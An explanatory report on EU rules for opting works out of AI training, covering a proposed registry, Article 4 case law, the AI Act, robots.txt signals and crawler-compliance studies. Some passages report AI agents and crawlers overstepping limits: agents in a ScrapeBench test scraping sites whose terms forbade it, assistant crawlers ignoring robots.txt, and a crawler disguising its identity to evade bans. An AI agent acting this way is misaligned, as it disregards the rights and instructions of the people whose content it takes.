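The Commission's researchers want registration to be open to every rights holder, with an automated channel for bulk uploads and online forms for individual entries. A picture agency could write one program to register a million photographs. An illustrator with 600 drawings would need 20 hours to fill in the forms if each took two minutes, and she would have to return whenever she finished another drawing.

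The British government considered a similar "do not train" registry in its December 2024 consultation. According to Pinsent Masons, respondents objected that opting out would burden individuals and small firms and be impossible across many platforms and copies. The government has shelved the plan while it gathers more evidence. A fingerprint registry would address part of that objection, since one entry covers many copies, but creators would still have to make the entries.

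Intermediaries could take over much of that work. A portfolio host could calculate the code when an artist uploads a picture and ask her once whether to register a refusal. A collecting society could do the same for its members. The pilot's reliance on industry and national bodies suits this approach, and Spawning's figures suggest that most entries would arrive in bulk anyway. Creators without such an organisation would still have to fill in the forms themselves. The result for the illustrator would depend largely on whether an organisation in her country accepted her.

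Proving ownership is harder. The illustrator can calculate the code for her drawing, but so can anyone who has downloaded it. Common Crawl's *CommonsDB, ISCC, Spaghetti, and Meatballs* explains that CommonsDB requires each declaration to carry a time stamp and a signature tied to a web domain. This identifies who made the declaration but does not prove that the claim is true. An artist without her own domain would need someone else to sign for her.

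Keller and Posth would leave verification to many registries, run by organisations that know the works and can correct errors. They want the EU's intellectual property office (EUIPO) to certify these registries and combine their records in one view. This seems more practical than asking a central office to check the ownership of every snapshot in Europe, but it would carry over errors in existing records. An EUIPO study of May 2026 found that information about copyright works is often incomplete, inconsistent or inaccessible, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The EUIPO's Metadata Mapping Study*. A bulk upload from a flawed database could register the wrong owners for the work of thousands of photographers at once.

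Honest users can also make conflicting claims. A photographer might offer the same picture through two agencies, one of which refuses AI training while the other licenses it. The registry could let any refusal take priority, which would protect creators, and a developer would lose one picture out of billions. But then a stranger could block AI training on a work in the public domain, or on one whose owner wants AI companies to use it. Records like those in CommonsDB could help to rebut false claims about public domain works. An owner whose work was wrongly blocked would need the complaint and dispute procedures that the Commission's researchers also examined.

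A false claim earns the claimant little while a registry only records refusals. If the registry led to payment, someone who registered another person's picture first might collect the money. The study rules out a marketplace within the registry itself, but the Kluwer post suggests that its records could later support one elsewhere. Balan, Black and colleagues had already combined a registry with payment in *DECORAIT* (2023), a research design in which creators record consent on a shared ledger, software traces their work by visual matching, and creators receive rewards for its use.

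### Cost and compliance

STM, the scholarly publishers' trade association, is among the sceptics. In its notice *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry*, it objects that the registry would be expensive to build and maintain and would not settle whether AI companies comply. The feasibility study did model costs, but the larger expense may fall on the bodies outside the central system that verify claims and handle disputes.

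STM's members also stand to gain less from a registry than most creators, because they run their own websites, have their own engineers and already use established identifiers for their articles. The illustrator has none of these, and a registry entry would be her only opt-out that still applied to the café's copy.

The Hellenic Copyright Organization's *New study on the establishment of an EU-level text and data mining* summarises the study as concluding that a registry would add to the other tools without replacing them. That answers a fear of duplication but not STM's point about compliance. A registry could help with compliance indirectly, because a public, dated entry would make it hard for a developer to claim that it could not have found the refusal. The entry would not show whether the developer had trained on the work anyway.

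Creative Commons, a non-profit best known for licences that let people share their work freely, also proposed a common standard and an EU registry of opt-outs in its *Key Issues* (2026) for a Commission consultation. It complained that existing tools are ignored and that copyright status is hard to determine, which affects people who want to use open works as well as those who want to refuse AI training.

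The Commission has said only that it will consider possible next steps. Developers would also have to agree to consult the registry, or be required to by law. Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, shared a panel with the Dutch collecting society Pictoright and a Commission official at the CommonsDB conference in September 2026 (McCarthy, 2026, *Reflecting on the CommonsDB Final Conference*), but taking part does not commit the company to checking registry entries.

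## Making a reservation count under EU law

A registry entry or a line in robots.txt binds a developer only if the law gives it effect. In the European Union, Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive gives legal effect to opt-outs, which lawyers call rights reservations, if they meet its conditions.

### What Article 4 permits

The directive defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to find information, such as patterns and trends. Suppose a developer's crawler finds the illustrator's drawing on the café's website. The developer may copy the drawing without permission if three conditions are met.

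1. It has lawful access. An open web page is enough, but a page behind a paywall is not if the crawler got round the paywall.
2. It copies the drawing for text and data mining. Companies may do this for profit, and they may keep the copy for as long as the mining requires.
3. The rights holder has not "expressly reserved" this use "in an appropriate manner".

The appropriate way to reserve rights depends on whether the work is on the open web. If it is, under the directive's preamble, rightsholders can use only machine-readable means, such as metadata or a website's terms and conditions. A contract or public declaration can be enough for other works, such as printed books. The two online examples have caused most of the later disputes. Software can easily read a metadata field, but terms and conditions are usually long and written for people.

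Only the rights holder can reserve rights in a work. The café owns no rights in the illustrator's drawing, so a rule in its robots.txt file may not count as her reservation. Any reservation she has made herself is on her portfolio page.

Article 4 refers to reserving the use of works, not of particular copies, which suggests that one valid reservation covers a drawing wherever it appears. The opposing argument is that software looking at the café's copy would find no reservation, and requiring machine-readable signals would make little sense if developers also had to obey signals they could not find. None of the court cases described below settled this.

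Article 3 of the directive lets research organisations, libraries and museums mine works for scientific research even if the rights holder has reserved their rights. Creative Commons has asked the European Commission to clarify and broaden this exception.

### What the AI Act adds

Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. They must identify and respect reservations made under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive, using state-of-the-art technology where necessary. The duty has applied since August 2025. It gives creators no new way to opt out and no right to sue over a breach, but it lets a regulator act without waiting for a creator to sue.

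The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Under Measure 1.3, companies that sign the code agree to use crawlers that follow robots.txt. They also agree to respect other machine-readable protocols if a standards body has adopted them, or if they are technically workable, widely used by rights holders and broadly agreed in talks at EU level. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in July 2025.

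Measure 1.3 gives robots.txt much stronger standing than opt-outs attached to the work itself. A developer that signed the code must follow robots.txt now, but it does not have to read a photographer's metadata field until that field is formally adopted or widely used. Photographers have little reason to fill in a field that developers do not read, so it may never become widely used.

The AI Act also tries to cover training outside Europe. Copyright law generally governs copying within a country's own territory, and many developers train their models in the United States. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, states that any company placing a general-purpose model on the EU market should meet the copyright duty wherever the training took place. Recitals guide how a law is read but do not impose duties by themselves. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*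 (Quintais, 2025) examines whether the Act improperly extends EU rules beyond Europe's borders. If it does, a European creator's reservation may offer little protection against a developer that trains elsewhere.

### Reservations that courts have examined

Courts in three countries have considered the wording or code that rights holders used.

| Case | What the rights holder relied on | Result |
|---|---|---|
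| Kneschke v LAION, Hamburg Regional Court, September 2024 | A stock agency's terms of use | Not decided, though the judges leaned towards valid |
| Kneschke v LAION, Hamburg appeal court, December 2025 | The same terms | Not valid for copying in 2021 |
| DPG Media v HowardsHome, Amsterdam District Court, October 2024 | Robots.txt rules against named AI crawlers | Not valid against HowardsHome |
| BoligPortal v ReData, Denmark | A written policy on a public web page | Valid |

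In 2021 LAION, which compiles image collections, downloaded a picture by the German photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website to check that it matched its description. The agency's terms prohibited using automated programs to access the site or its content for any purpose, such as downloading, indexing or scraping. The clause was in ordinary English and did not mention AI training. According to SAA, which represents collecting societies for film and television authors, LAION replied that the opt-out was not machine-readable.

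The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim because LAION's copying fell under the exception for scientific research. The judges did not need to rule on the reservation, but according to Mondaq's *Text and Data Mining for AI Training*, they suggested that ordinary language could be machine-readable if technology existed that could detect it.

The appeal court rejected that approach. It held that machines must be able to interpret a reservation, not merely detect it, and that Kneschke had not shown that they could interpret the agency's terms in 2021. For example, a simple program could have found the word "scraping" on the page, but to interpret the clause it would also have had to determine that the ban covered this picture and this purpose.

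The date of the copying matters under this test. Language models can now read a clause like the agency's and explain what it forbids, so a photographer who sued over a copy made in 2026 could rely on the same words and might win. He would have to prove when the developer made the copy and what crawlers could do then. The appeal court also limited its reasoning to the preparation of data before training and left open whether the exception covers training a generative model.

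DPG Media and other Dutch publishers used robots.txt, as lawyers would now recommend. They sued HowardsHome, a company that monitors news sites for business customers. The publishers' files disallowed named AI crawlers such as GPTBot but did not name HowardsHome's crawler, so the Amsterdam court found no reservation that applied to it. Garrigues, a Spanish law firm, interprets the Dutch judgment as a test of whether software could detect and process a reservation in practice, which is close to the later Hamburg test.

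The Danish court was more lenient. Garrigues reports that it accepted a written policy on a public web page as a valid reservation, although such a text would be no easier for software to interpret than the German agency's terms. The firm argues that developers cannot apply Article 4(3) uniformly across the EU if the meaning of "appropriate" varies by country. Creators have the same difficulty, since a written policy that protects a website in Denmark may not be valid in Hamburg.

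A creator may not need a reservation if a developer's use goes beyond text and data mining. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, in November 2025, the Munich Regional Court found that this was the case for song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised. GEMA, the German collecting society for music, brought the case for songwriters who could not easily have shown what a model had stored.

### Advocate General Szpunar's opinion

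The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, can make national courts apply one reading of Article 4, and it now has its first case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian firm that runs several web portals, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot. Like Company's example is a 2023 article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), a user asked Gemini to summarise the article, and Gemini added a pool, with measurements, that the article did not mention.

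A Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, two of them about training. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose advice does not bind the judges, recommended that they decline to answer those two. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he reasoned that Like Company had no evidence that Google trained Gemini on its articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use the press publishers' right covers.

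The point about online use would not defeat an author's claim. Like Company relied on a separate right that the directive gives to press publishers, and it told the Court that it claimed no copyright in the articles. The illustrator and the novelist have copyright, which covers copying of any kind, so they could still ask a court to rule on training if they could show that a developer had used their work.

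Szpunar discussed training anyway, for completeness, though he cautions in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional. He thinks training involves copying protected works and that Article 4 generally permits the copying. He also concludes that the "three-step test" in international copyright law does not require a narrower reading of Article 4. The test allows exceptions only in special cases that neither conflict with a work's normal exploitation nor unreasonably harm the rights holder.

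Part of that reasoning depends on claims about the market, such as the high cost of licensing works one by one. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counted 34 passages where Szpunar makes such a claim, 18 of them without a source. Schrepel accepts that several of the claims are standard economics. But Szpunar also acknowledges that free training would reduce licensing revenue, so whether the exception is fair to rights holders depends partly on how strong the evidence is on each side.

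*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German summary of the opinion, sets out the limits Szpunar places on the exception. Developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or bypass technical protection. They must also respect machine-readable reservations. Szpunar treats robots.txt as a common way to make a reservation and expressly includes Google-Extended. He thinks terms of use can be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret them, but he would prefer uniform standards. For checking compliance, he refers rights holders to the training-data summaries that the AI Act requires.

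His view of terms of use resembles the Hamburg appeal court's, but it is more favorable to someone suing over recent copying because he asks what crawlers can understand now. His acceptance of Google-Extended has a drawback for small site owners, because that token reserves rights only against Google. They might need a separate robots.txt line for every developer that creates its own token.

Not reserving rights affects chatbot answers differently from training. Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers who leave their articles open to everyone implicitly agree to let chatbots reuse them. He would find an infringement if a chatbot evaded a technical barrier, or if its answer copied an article's form of expression so recognisably that readers no longer needed the original. The facts in an article remain free for anyone to use. A local news site that has never reserved its rights could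 thus have a claim over a close paraphrase in Gemini but none over training.

Szpunar separately considers whether EU copyright law can protect works against training outside the Union, one of the hypothetical matters on which he may refine his views. He is more definite about chatbot answers, finding that the press publishers' right can apply without breaching the principle that copyright is territorial.

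The Court's judges began deliberating on 3 November but have not ruled, and no date for the judgment has appeared. The judgment may not settle what form a reservation must take. The four questions in Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026) concern only whether training copies works, whether the exception covers it and how the law treats chatbot answers. However, *AI and the Redefinition of Law in Code*, a Mondaq article by the Maltese lawyer Ian Gauci, lists the meaning of an "appropriate" reservation among the questions before the Court. Two other Hungarian cases on generative AI, *Manchester United Fanatics Klub* and *Mobilguru*, are pending.

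### The Commission's unfinished list

Courts judge one reservation at a time, often years after the copying. Paul Keller, who co-edits the IETF's draft vocabulary for AI preferences, argues in *LAION Round 2* on the Kluwer Copyright Blog that courts cannot supply the shared terms that software needs to obey reservations automatically. LAION similarly argued in the appeal that a restriction is machine-readable only if software can find, understand and classify it without the risk of misinterpretation.

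Several groups have written such terms, and their categories differ. Cloudflare's Content Signals began with three categories. Really Simple Licensing, a protocol backed mainly by US online publishers, uses robots.txt to direct crawlers to a licence file, where the owner can set rules for AI training, live answers, search or all automated processing. Keller considers the last category close to text and data mining in EU law. Refusing only AI training is narrower and might not stop a company like HowardsHome, which mines articles for other purposes.

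The Commission consulted from December 2025 to January 2026 on a planned list of protocols that developers should respect under the AI Act and the code. In its account of the results, CEPIC, the picture agencies' association, reports an evaluation of seven protocols and strong disagreement between rights holders. The Commission then held a workshop on 2 June 2026 and published a summary of it by 10 June, according to CEPIC's *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026).

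No agreed list had emerged by the autumn. On 2 September the Disruptive Competition Project was still urging the Commission not to mandate mechanisms it considered ineffective, and on 19 October Creative Commons told the Commission that there was "no agreed standard". Biga (2026) defends the EU opt-out rule in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, but argues that it is a workable compromise only if everyone knows which reservations are valid, which in practice means standard machine-readable ones.

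The choice of protocols will affect creators differently. If the list contains only robots.txt and similar files, it will mainly help people who run websites. Photographers would gain more from a list that included metadata fields, because they could then make a recognised reservation without a host's help. A long list would protect more kinds of work but give developers more signals to reconcile, which would be harder for small developers than for Google.

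### Who makes reservations in practice

Collecting societies can reserve a whole repertoire at once. Sacem, the French society for songwriters, composers and music publishers, announced in October 2023 that it had opted its members' works out of text and data mining. Most of its more than 200,000 members did not have to do anything. But a society can reserve only the rights its members have entrusted to it, so an illustrator who belongs to no society, or to one that does not manage the relevant rights, is not covered by a declaration like Sacem's.

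Record companies have written to developers directly. In May 2024 Sony Music published a declaration opting out its recordings and songs, and sent letters to more than 700 AI developers and streaming services. Warner Music published a similar notice that July. Much of the record companies' music is on streaming services and video platforms whose robots.txt files they do not control, so they have the same problem as the illustrator. But they have the staff to identify and write to hundreds of companies, and the recipients know that Sony can afford to sue.

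Book publishers often put the reservation in the book. In October 2024, Penguin Random House changed its standard copyright page to prohibit AI training and reserve its titles from the EU exception. This may work well for printed books, since a declaration can be enough outside the open web. Unlike a robots.txt rule, the reservation also stays with a pirated copy if the copy includes the copyright page. The invented novelist would benefit if his publisher used such a page, although the publisher might later license the book.

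Individuals rarely appear among the people making formal reservations. Kneschke himself relied on his agency's terms. Professional associations can supply some of the missing advice. In November, the German association of specialist journalists published Solmecke (2026), *KI-Training, Chatbots und Web-Crawling*, a lawyer's guide for its members. Nobody appears to have counted valid reservations by type of owner, so the claim that large organisations make most of them is based on public announcements, which an ordinary creator would have no reason to issue.

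### Whether the rules favour people with lawyers

Large organisations' declarations may protect their works less than they appear to. A press release or letter is no more machine-readable than the stock agency's terms, so on a strict reading it would not reserve works that are publicly available online. Sony told developers directly of its refusal in its letters, but the cases above did not test whether a developer's knowledge can make up for the wrong form. Dutch publishers with legal departments also lost because of a gap in their robots.txt files, which a competent web developer could have closed.

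Legal resources matter more once a developer disputes the reservation. Kneschke failed because he could not prove what machines were able to interpret in 2021. A claimant would probably need expert evidence about crawlers to prove this, and in Germany the loser normally pays much of the other side's legal costs. A news group can accept that expense for the sake of a useful precedent, but the risk alone could stop an illustrator with little income to spare from suing.

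One short rule may be enough for most site owners to reserve their rights without a lawyer. Measure 1.3 obliges developers that signed the code to follow robots.txt, and Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a reservation. Once the four large developers begin honouring their shared name, two lines in robots.txt will be enough to refuse AI training by all of them.

These lines could also fix part of the weakness in the Dutch publishers' files. They name a use instead of a company, so a court might regard them as an express reservation against every developer. But a crawler that does not recognise the name will treat it as another crawler's and ignore the lines, as HowardsHome's could with GPTBot. The new lines also cover only AI training. Until a court decides, owners who want wider protection would still have to list other crawlers by name or block all crawlers, including those that bring readers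 from search engines.

The journalists can add the two lines in a few minutes for free, but the illustrator cannot because her host writes the file. The law would be more useful to her if a reservation in ordinary language counted, because she could write "I reserve this picture from text and data mining" in a caption or an account profile without anyone's permission.

Developers could afford to have a language model read many such sentences. If a developer crawled 50 million websites and had the model read a 4,000-token page from each, the 200 billion tokens would cost $20,000 at ten cents per million. Reading every caption would cost much more. Mistakes would be a harder problem than cost. If the model misread one page in a hundred, the developer would make the wrong decision about 500,000 sites, which is the risk of misinterpretation that LAION described. The developer could reduce the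 harm to creators by leaving out any site where the model was unsure, but would then lose some works whose owners had no objection.

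## Whether crawlers obey, and who can find out

Even a legally valid reservation doesn't protect a website's content if crawlers ignore it. Researchers test whether crawlers obey by blocking them in a website's robots.txt and recording which ones visit anyway. In these tests, the large companies' training crawlers have mostly obeyed, while most of the programs that fetch pages for chatbot users have not.

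### Training crawlers on two test sites

Liu and colleagues built two small websites with text, pictures and links. One used a wildcard rule to disallow every crawler from the whole site, and the other disallowed a list of AI crawlers by name. The researchers linked to both sites from pages they controlled, such as personal websites, so that crawlers could find them. They then recorded every request from September 2024 to March 2025.

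Nine AI crawlers visited the researchers' site uninvited, and seven obeyed its robots.txt file: Amazonbot, Applebot, CCBot, ClaudeBot, GPTBot, Meta-ExternalAgent and OAI-SearchBot. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, downloaded the file but did not obey it. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file, and the researchers could not explain the visit, since they had not asked ChatGPT about the site.

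The seven include the training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so the result is good news for anyone who can edit robots.txt. But the researchers watched for 21 crawlers, and 12 never visited. Those 12 may have been obeying robots.txt, or they may never have found two new sites with little on them. Developers would also have more reason to ignore robots.txt for a large news archive than for a few test pages.

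In a 2025 study cited in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026), Kim and colleagues used their university's web logs to follow 130 self-identified bots for 40 days while changing the rules in robots.txt. The bots complied less as the rules became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

Strictness matters because a mild rule is easy to obey. If a site closes only one folder, a crawler that would not have visited that folder anyway will appear to comply. Most opt-outs close the whole site, so a crawler that obeys collects no content. Figures based on mild rules will therefore make opt-outs look more effective than they are. Liu and colleagues used the strictest rule, which makes their results stronger evidence that the seven crawlers that obeyed it respect opt-outs. Kim's team also watched a much wider range of bots, and there is no reason to expect an obscure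 scraper to behave like GPTBot.

### Assistant crawlers and AI agents

In November 2024 Liu and colleagues also asked chatbots to visit their closed sites. ChatGPT's and Meta's own assistants read robots.txt and stayed out. The researchers then tried the 5,000 most popular third-party apps for ChatGPT. Some of these apps fetch web pages through their makers' own crawlers, and the researchers identified 23 of these crawlers. Only one read robots.txt and obeyed it, one misread it because of a bug, one usually skipped it, and the other 20 never requested it.

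ChatGPT's own crawler, ChatGPT-User, later changed its behaviour. *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, a 2025 study by Cui, Zha and colleagues, found it fetching addresses on the researchers' web server that their robots.txt closed to it, although OpenAI's documentation still promised compliance. OpenAI removed that promise on 9 December 2025, according to PPC Land, which covers the marketing industry. Perplexity also does not promise to obey robots.txt for pages that a user requests, while Anthropic states that all three of its bots respect the file.

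Chen and colleagues tested these positions between 15 September and 10 November 2026. They put pages containing unguessable codes on two websites, asked AI services questions about them, and matched each answer to the request that reached the server. Each web address carried a tag for one service, so the researchers could identify a visitor even if it gave a misleading name. Anthropic's Claude-User requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9 percent of its page requests. The researchers saw no such request from ChatGPT-User or from the crawler of xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok.

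The test sites allowed every crawler to visit every page, so the experiment shows which crawlers read the rules but not whether they would follow them. This matters more for the favourable result than for the unfavourable ones, because Anthropic's crawler could read a ban and still ignore it. A crawler that never reads the file can obey a ban only if its company has learned of the rule some other way.

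The xAI crawler was also hard to identify. Its requests came from more than a thousand networks and were labeled as coming from an ordinary web browser, so a site owner who wants to refuse it has no name to put in robots.txt.

An owner who refuses training may welcome live visits made to answer a chatbot user's request, since the answer can link to the site. But Liu and colleagues saw Meta use the same crawler names for both purposes, so an owner who finds Meta-ExternalAgent in a server log cannot tell which purpose the visit served.

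People can also direct general-purpose AI agents to collect material from a website. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tested six agents on sites whose rules explicitly prohibited scraping. All six fetched robots.txt at least 60 percent of the time, and the agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI did so almost every time. Reading the rules did not make them comply more often. In 69.7 percent of the explanations the agents gave for scraping a prohibited site, they reasoned that robots.txt allowed it and disregarded the terms of service. If an owner has refused scraping only in ordinary language, these agents are therefore likely to treat an open robots.txt as permission.

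### Figures from companies that sell protection

Larger traffic figures come from companies that sell services to publishers. TollBit, which charges AI companies for access to publishers' pages, reports that 15 percent of AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses closed by robots.txt. TollBit gains customers if publishers believe that robots.txt does not work. The figure also includes the type of visit to which OpenAI and Perplexity say robots.txt may not apply, so it does not measure broken promises or unlawful training.

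ScalePost, which sells publishers data on how AI services use their sites, tracked more than 50 publisher properties. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests to these properties in 30 days, and that only 0.15 percent were for robots.txt. That is about 1.5 million requests, or roughly 1,000 per property per day. The robots.txt specification advises crawlers not to rely on a saved copy for more than 24 hours, so each needs to read the file only about once a day. A crawler that does this and then fetches 10,000 permitted pages is complying, even though only 0.01 percent of its requests are for robots.txt.

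Some crawlers evade bans by hiding their identity. *terms.txt* reports that in August 2025 Cloudflare documented Perplexity using undeclared names and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had barred its declared crawler. Cloudflare sells blocking services, but it also carries traffic for many websites and can see patterns that a single site cannot. Research cited by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found moderate compliance among AI bots and traced some of the failures to programs using another bot's name. In a site's logs, this impersonation makes the company whose bot was copied look less compliant than it is and hides the impersonator's violations.

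Compliance rates therefore depend on which programs researchers count. A study limited to large companies' declared training crawlers will find that they mostly obey. Including assistant crawlers, apps and undeclared scrapers lowers the rate, but studies that identify visitors only by the names they give will miss the undeclared scrapers.

### The shared training signal

With the shared name that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed in October 2026, a site owner could keep everything except a press kit out of AI training by writing this, an example that Sasson (2026) takes from the draft in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*:

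```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

Because the name is a control token, a site owner who uses "Disallow" here is asking companies not to train on the pages, without asking their crawlers to stay away.

The companies differ in timing and in what they will take the line to mean.

| Company | When it will honour the line | What the line will affect |
|---|---|---|
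| Anthropic | Work has begun, with no date | AI training |
| Google | Early 2027 | Gemini training, and live use of pages in Gemini products |
| Microsoft | Early 2027; its older page tags stop counting on 1 March 2027 | AI training; a separate preference covers live use |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Training of foundation models; its existing crawler rules stay in force |

Google doesn't let site owners refuse training without also refusing Gemini's live use of their content. Microsoft lets them refuse each separately, but warns that refusing live use could make a site less visible in its AI products.

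Under the draft, a wildcard group in a robots.txt file never matches the new name, so even an owner who closed a site to all crawlers years ago has to add new lines to state the shared preference.

### The IETF's own drafts

The IETF's AI Preferences working group has spent nearly two years on the same problem. Cooper says the group was formed partly because signatories to the EU's code of practice for AI models needed a standard way to read preferences. Participants from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have been active in the group, while OpenAI has contributed little.

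The group has adopted two drafts. One defines a vocabulary of uses, such as AI training and search. The other, *AI Preference Attachment* by Illyes and Thomson (2026), specifies how to attach those preferences to web content. In robots.txt its version looks like this:

```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

These lines allow every crawler to fetch the site but not to train on it. A server can also send the last line with an individual page or picture, which would suit a host whose users disagree about training.

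"Content-Usage" is a new kind of line that existing software does not support. Google's robots.txt reader, for example, discards lines it does not recognise. The shared signal uses only the User-agent, Allow and Disallow lines that crawlers can already read, which Cooper considers its main advantage. Its definition of training comes from the working group, which has not yet considered the signal.

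The group has made slow progress on its own drafts. The IETF's page for Keller and Thomson's *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (2025) listed August 2026 as the target for sending it to the body that approves standards. In November Cooper said the wording on training was nearly settled and the definition of search was mostly agreed, but the group was still arguing over live use. Alex Springer, the technical lead of the publishers' coalition SPUR, criticised the four companies for backing a different draft before the group had finished. He also objects that the companies' draft treats training as permitted unless a publisher refuses.

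The IETF's decision could still matter legally, even if the companies do not wait for it. According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), signatories to the code of practice must also follow any later version of robots.txt that the IETF shows to be workable for developers and rights holders. For now the four companies honour the shared signal by choice, but if the IETF built it into a new version of robots.txt, the code's other signatories could have to follow it too.

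### What the signal does for a small site

The hypothetical local newsroom would no longer have to keep track of every crawler that the four companies run. That is a lot of work even for Google, whose robots.txt now names 41 AI crawlers, alongside the shared signal, to keep them out of Google Maps (Rijo, 2026, *Google blocks 41 AI crawlers from Maps in its own robots.txt*). If OpenAI launches a training crawler under a new name next year, two lines that the journalists wrote today should already cover it.

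The journalists would still need a list, however. Liu and colleagues classed 14 of the 24 names they studied as relating to training data collection, and only three of those (ClaudeBot, Google-Extended and GPTBot) belong to the four companies. The other 11 would have to be listed, including those of ByteDance, Meta and Common Crawl. Meta has not committed to the shared signal, and ByteDance's crawler ignored robots.txt in the test. The signal adds most at Microsoft, which had no training token among the 24 names and has relied on page tags until now.

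Cooper finds the lack of a search option striking because two of the signal's backers, Google and Microsoft, run almost the entire web search market and could have made it simple to declare "search yes, training no". The signal also doesn't stop the four companies from getting pages indirectly. Paul Bannister, an executive at Raptive, which manages advertising for independent publishers, called it "window dressing" because the companies have not promised to avoid Common Crawl or data bought from scrapers. He still considered it worth having as one more control.

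The signal makes it easier for hosts to protect customers by default, since a host could now refuse training once for all of them without maintaining a list of crawlers. The illustrator would still depend on her host to do this.

Compliance is harder to check if owners rely on the signal alone, because a server log cannot show whether a company trained on a page. Owners who want evidence should therefore also keep their existing rules against named crawlers. OpenAI says it will continue to respect those rules.

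### What obedience cannot undo

Obeying robots.txt today does not remove the pages a crawler collected last year. OpenAI's announcement does not mention pages the company already holds. Developers reuse collections for new models, so a company could train a model in 2027 on a page collected in 2022, even if the page's owner has since opted out.

Common Crawl extends this problem to developers who never crawled the site themselves. Cui and colleagues compared site owners' rules for 11 AI companies' bots with their rules for Common Crawl's CCBot and found 5,880 conflicts. A site that disallows GPTBot but allows CCBot, for example, leaves its pages available to OpenAI through Common Crawl. The researchers also found that FineWeb, a popular open training dataset built from Common Crawl, contains pages from sites that explicitly restrict AI training.

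Some owners have asked Common Crawl to remove old pages. In November 2025 the journalist Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that Common Crawl had told publishers it was removing their articles, but that he could still find them in its archives. Its director told him that the archive's file format does not allow deletion. Common Crawl denied misleading publishers. Even completely deleting the pages from the archives would not remove them from copies that developers had already downloaded, or from collections such as FineWeb built from those copies.

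Common Crawl's archive could help developers respect opt-outs, because it stores sites' robots.txt files as well as their pages. Liu and colleagues used those files to trace two years of blocking. A developer could use them to identify sites that have since refused training and drop all their pages, including those collected before the refusal. The developer would lose some data, but site owners would not have to do anything more.

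Models already trained are harder to correct. Cui and colleagues gave AI models the beginnings of sentences from websites that restrict AI crawlers and checked whether the models could finish them. Of 2,622 sentences, closed models had memorised 382 (15 percent) and openly released models 93 (4 percent). Some of the output was nearly identical to articles published by the US news sites al.com and pennlive.com.

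Memorisation shows that the text reached the training data, but not that a crawler broke a rule. The developer could have collected the article before the ban, taken it from Common Crawl or found it on another site that had republished it. The invented news group syndicates its articles to dozens of websites, so it would have trouble ruling out republication.

### What a site owner can see

A web server keeps a log of its visitors. Suppose the newsroom's robots.txt closes its drafts folder to a crawler called ExampleBot, and the log contains these entries:

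```
198.51.100.7 [12/Nov/2026:09:14:02] "GET /robots.txt" 200 "ExampleBot/1.0"
198.51.100.7 [12/Nov/2026:09:14:05] "GET /drafts/flood-report" 200 "ExampleBot/1.0"
```

Each entry gives the visitor's network address, the time, the page requested, a status code and the name the visitor used. The code 200 means the server sent the page. Here a visitor read the rules and fetched a closed draft three seconds later.

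The journalists would then have to confirm that the visitor really was ExampleBot, since any program can use that name. Some companies publish the network addresses their crawlers use. OpenAI, Meta and Common Crawl did so when Liu and colleagues checked, but Anthropic did not, so an entry naming ClaudeBot could not be verified that way. Engineers are working on a stronger check in which a bot signs its requests cryptographically.

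Cloudflare's *New Robots.txt tab for tracking crawler compliance* (2025) describes a screen that saves site owners from reading logs by hand. The screen lists the crawlers that requested pages that robots.txt disallows, the companies behind them and the number of violations. Only people who manage a domain on Cloudflare can use it, and it covers only the crawlers that Cloudflare recognises.

Website owners can also easily test whether AI assistants obey robots.txt. Search Engine World, a website for search specialists, gave each of 12 assistants two secret addresses that no other page linked to. Its robots.txt allowed access to one and blocked the other, so any visit to a blocked page had to come from the assistant given its address. The two journalists could repeat this in an afternoon, but it tests only live fetching, not the collection of training data.

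Visit counts can also mislead, because one logged visit may supply a single answer or thousands. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reuse a page fetched for one user to answer others, and that an old version can affect answers for 30 minutes to a day or more after the page changes.

An illustrator with a hosted portfolio has less evidence to check because the host keeps the server log. Neither she nor the novelist can see who fetched copies of their work from a café's website or a pirate library. Site operators are usually best able to detect a breach, and large ones have staff who monitor traffic.

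### The EU's training-data summaries

The AI Act is meant to give rights holders another source of information. Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission says the summary should name the large public datasets and the crawlers the company used, give the collection period, and list the top 10 percent of the domains it scraped, measured by how much material it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies need list only the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

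A large developer that scraped ten million domains would list one million of them. If the local newsroom ranked three-millionth, its absence from the list would not show whether the developer had used its articles. A small developer that scraped the same ten million domains would list only 1,000.

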